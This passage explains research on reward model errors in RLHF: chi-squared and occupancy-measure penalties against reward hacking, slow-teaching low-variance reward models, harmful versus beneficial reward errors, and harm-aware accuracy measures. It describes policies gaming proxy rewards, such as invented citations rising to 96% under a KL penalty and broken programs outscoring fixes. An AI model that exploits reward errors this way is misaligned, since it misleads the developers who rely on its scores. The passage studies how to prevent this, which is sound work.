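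A short calculation shows what this buys. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation. The learned reward is then ρ times the true reward, plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward. Moving to a new policy can't change the average of that error by more than the square root of the chi-squared divergence, D. Therefore

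gain in true reward ≥ (gain in learned reward − √((1 − ρ²) · D)) / ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and D is 1. If the learned reward rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If the learned reward rises by only 0.5, the bound is negative, so the true reward is not guaranteed to rise. A higher correlation shrinks the subtracted term, so it allows a weaker penalty. The bound holds for heavy-tailed errors too, as long as their variance is finite.

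The new penalty also changes the shape of the exact solution. Under a penalty of β times the chi-squared divergence, a response's probability rises in a straight line with its learned reward:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · (1 + (r(x, y) − c)/(2β))

Here c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and negative values are set to zero. In the earlier example, the rate of invented citations rose from 0.1% to 96% under the KL penalty at β = 0.1. Under the chi-squared penalty with the same β, it rises only to 0.6%. This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because the same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong. Still, an isolated reward error raises a response's probability less when the increase is linear rather than exponential, and so does a deserved high reward for a rare, excellent response.

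Laidlaw and colleagues' second change concerns tasks with many steps. They compare the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there, instead of only their choices in a given situation. A driving policy that steers slightly too far left at every moment makes nearly the same choices as the reference policy but ends up off the road. If a complete response counts as one action, the two comparisons are the same, so this change matters more for agents than for single answers.

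The team tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. Penalising differences in occupancy led to better true reward in all four. In some, the ordinary penalty was hard to tune to prevent hacking while still allowing much improvement. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to their weight than KL penalties and often gave a higher true reward. A developer still has to choose the weight without knowing the correlation, because measuring it requires the true reward.

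### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The results so far mostly concern where optimisation could lead. Real training takes a limited number of steps, and some accurate reward models make those steps very small. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, each response has its own adjustable number, its logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. During training, the logit changes at the rate

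π(y) · (r(y) − average learned reward)

If all of a policy's responses get nearly the same score, each score is close to the average, so training hardly changes the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that low reward variance flattens the objective and slows learning, even if the reward model ranks responses correctly.

For example, suppose every prompt has one good and one bad response, and the policy starts by writing each half of the time. Reward model 1 orders every pair correctly but with a gap of only 0.01. Reward model 2 has a gap of 1 but orders a fifth of the pairs the wrong way round. After ten units of training time:

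| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Gap in score | Good responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.01 | 51% |
| 2 | 80% | 1 | 76% |

With unlimited time and no KL penalty, the first reward model would produce the better policy. Multiplying its scores by 100 would also fix the problem here. Rescaling is harder when the scores are well spread on most prompts but bunched on a few, or when they are spread across the responses in a test set but not across the ones this policy writes. The variance depends on the policy, so the same reward model may train one language model quickly and another slowly.

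### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use the same rate formula to classify errors by their effect on the true reward during training. Suppose a user asks the policy to fix a faulty program, and rewards run from −1 to 1. A proper fix has a true reward of 1 and a 1% probability under the policy. A workaround has a true reward of 0.8 and a 20% probability. The other 79% is spread over many broken programs, each with a true reward of −1, so the average true reward is −0.62.

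| Error in the learned reward | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | A broken program scores higher than the fix | Harmful: the policy may learn to write it |
| A bad response, likelier than the best one, scores between the average and the best | A common broken program scores 0.5 | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| The wrong score is below the average | A broken program scores −0.8 instead of −1 | Usually benign |
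| The policy almost never writes the response | A bizarre program scores 1 | Benign for a limited time |
| A mediocre response, likelier than the best one, gets a low score | The workaround scores −1 instead of 0.8 | Can be beneficial: training may reach the fix sooner |

The last row is surprising. If the reward model scores everything correctly, the workaround's logit grows at 0.2 × 1.42 and the fix's at 0.01 × 1.62, so the workaround's grows about 18 times as fast. The fix has the highest score but at first becomes less likely. Once the policy writes the workaround almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and hardly any response's logit changes much. If the workaround scores −1 instead, only the fix scores above the average, and its probability rises from the start.

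Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is initially rare enough. The effect depends on how training on one response affects another. Learning the workaround may do no harm if it also makes the fix more likely, but if it makes the fix less likely, the policy may never reach the fix.

An error that lowers the score of a mediocre response helps only if training lasts long enough for the policy to find a better one. If the developer stops early, the policy could end up producing neither. The error also has to affect the right responses, and a developer who could identify those would already know a lot about the true reward.

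The benign categories have exceptions too. A score below the average is a serious error if the response is actually the best one. The guarantee for rare responses weakens quickly as training continues, so an error that has no effect early in training can still dominate the exact solution. In one setting of the theorem, with features of length 1 and errors of size 1, the trained policy stays within one percentage point of the policy that the true reward would have produced if the affected responses start with a total probability below 1 in 1.1 million. After twice as much training, the same guarantee requires a starting probability below 1 in 24 billion.

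The theory covers only a single prompt and a policy with fixed features, assumes exact gradients where real training estimates them from samples, and leaves out the KL penalty. Shang and colleagues tested one of its predictions on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They added two instructions to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and a program checked whether the model followed them. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 only if it followed both.

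When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the partial reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In other cases, the partial reward taught both instructions despite a large difference in difficulty, and the all-or-nothing reward failed. If the model almost never follows both instructions at first, the all-or-nothing reward gives it almost nothing to learn from.

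### Predicting the result of training

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, either on their own preference pairs or on a public benchmark such as RewardBench 2. This measure counts every wrong ordering equally and ignores the size of the scores. The first reward model in the table of slow and fast teachers would score best on it, and it would miss the error about response C if the test pairs rarely included C.

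Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that depends on the policy. It counts a wrong ordering as correct if the rejected response scores below the policy's average, since training would make that response less likely anyway. For example, if the chosen response scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the pair counts as correct when the policy's responses average 0.5, but as an error when they average 0.3. A further version gives more weight to pairs whose responses the policy is likely to write. Both versions require some samples or probabilities from the policy, but getting these takes little compute compared with training it.

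To test these measures, the team trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. The team computed each measure before training, then checked how well it predicted which reward models would raise the true reward most.

The harm-aware measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary ranking accuracy, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the possible improvement. Giving likely responses extra weight didn't consistently help. But every measure's rank correlation with the results stayed below 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With only 13 reward models, unrelated rankings typically produce correlations of about ±0.29, so a single value below 0.4 is weak evidence of any link. The main evidence for the harm-aware measure is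 that similar trends appeared across language models, with a second set of prompts, with a different stand-in and with a GPT model as judge.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. A benchmark's prompts and responses can differ a lot from those a particular policy encounters. Shang and colleagues also suspect that rankings contain too little information about the true reward for any ranking-based measure to be reliable.

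The harm-aware measure is less informative when the policy already writes better responses than those in the test pairs. Most rejected responses will then score below the policy's average, so nearly every reward model will do well. The measure also treats the labels as correct, so a reward model that favors long answers, as the raters did, will look accurate on it, just as it does on the ordinary measure.
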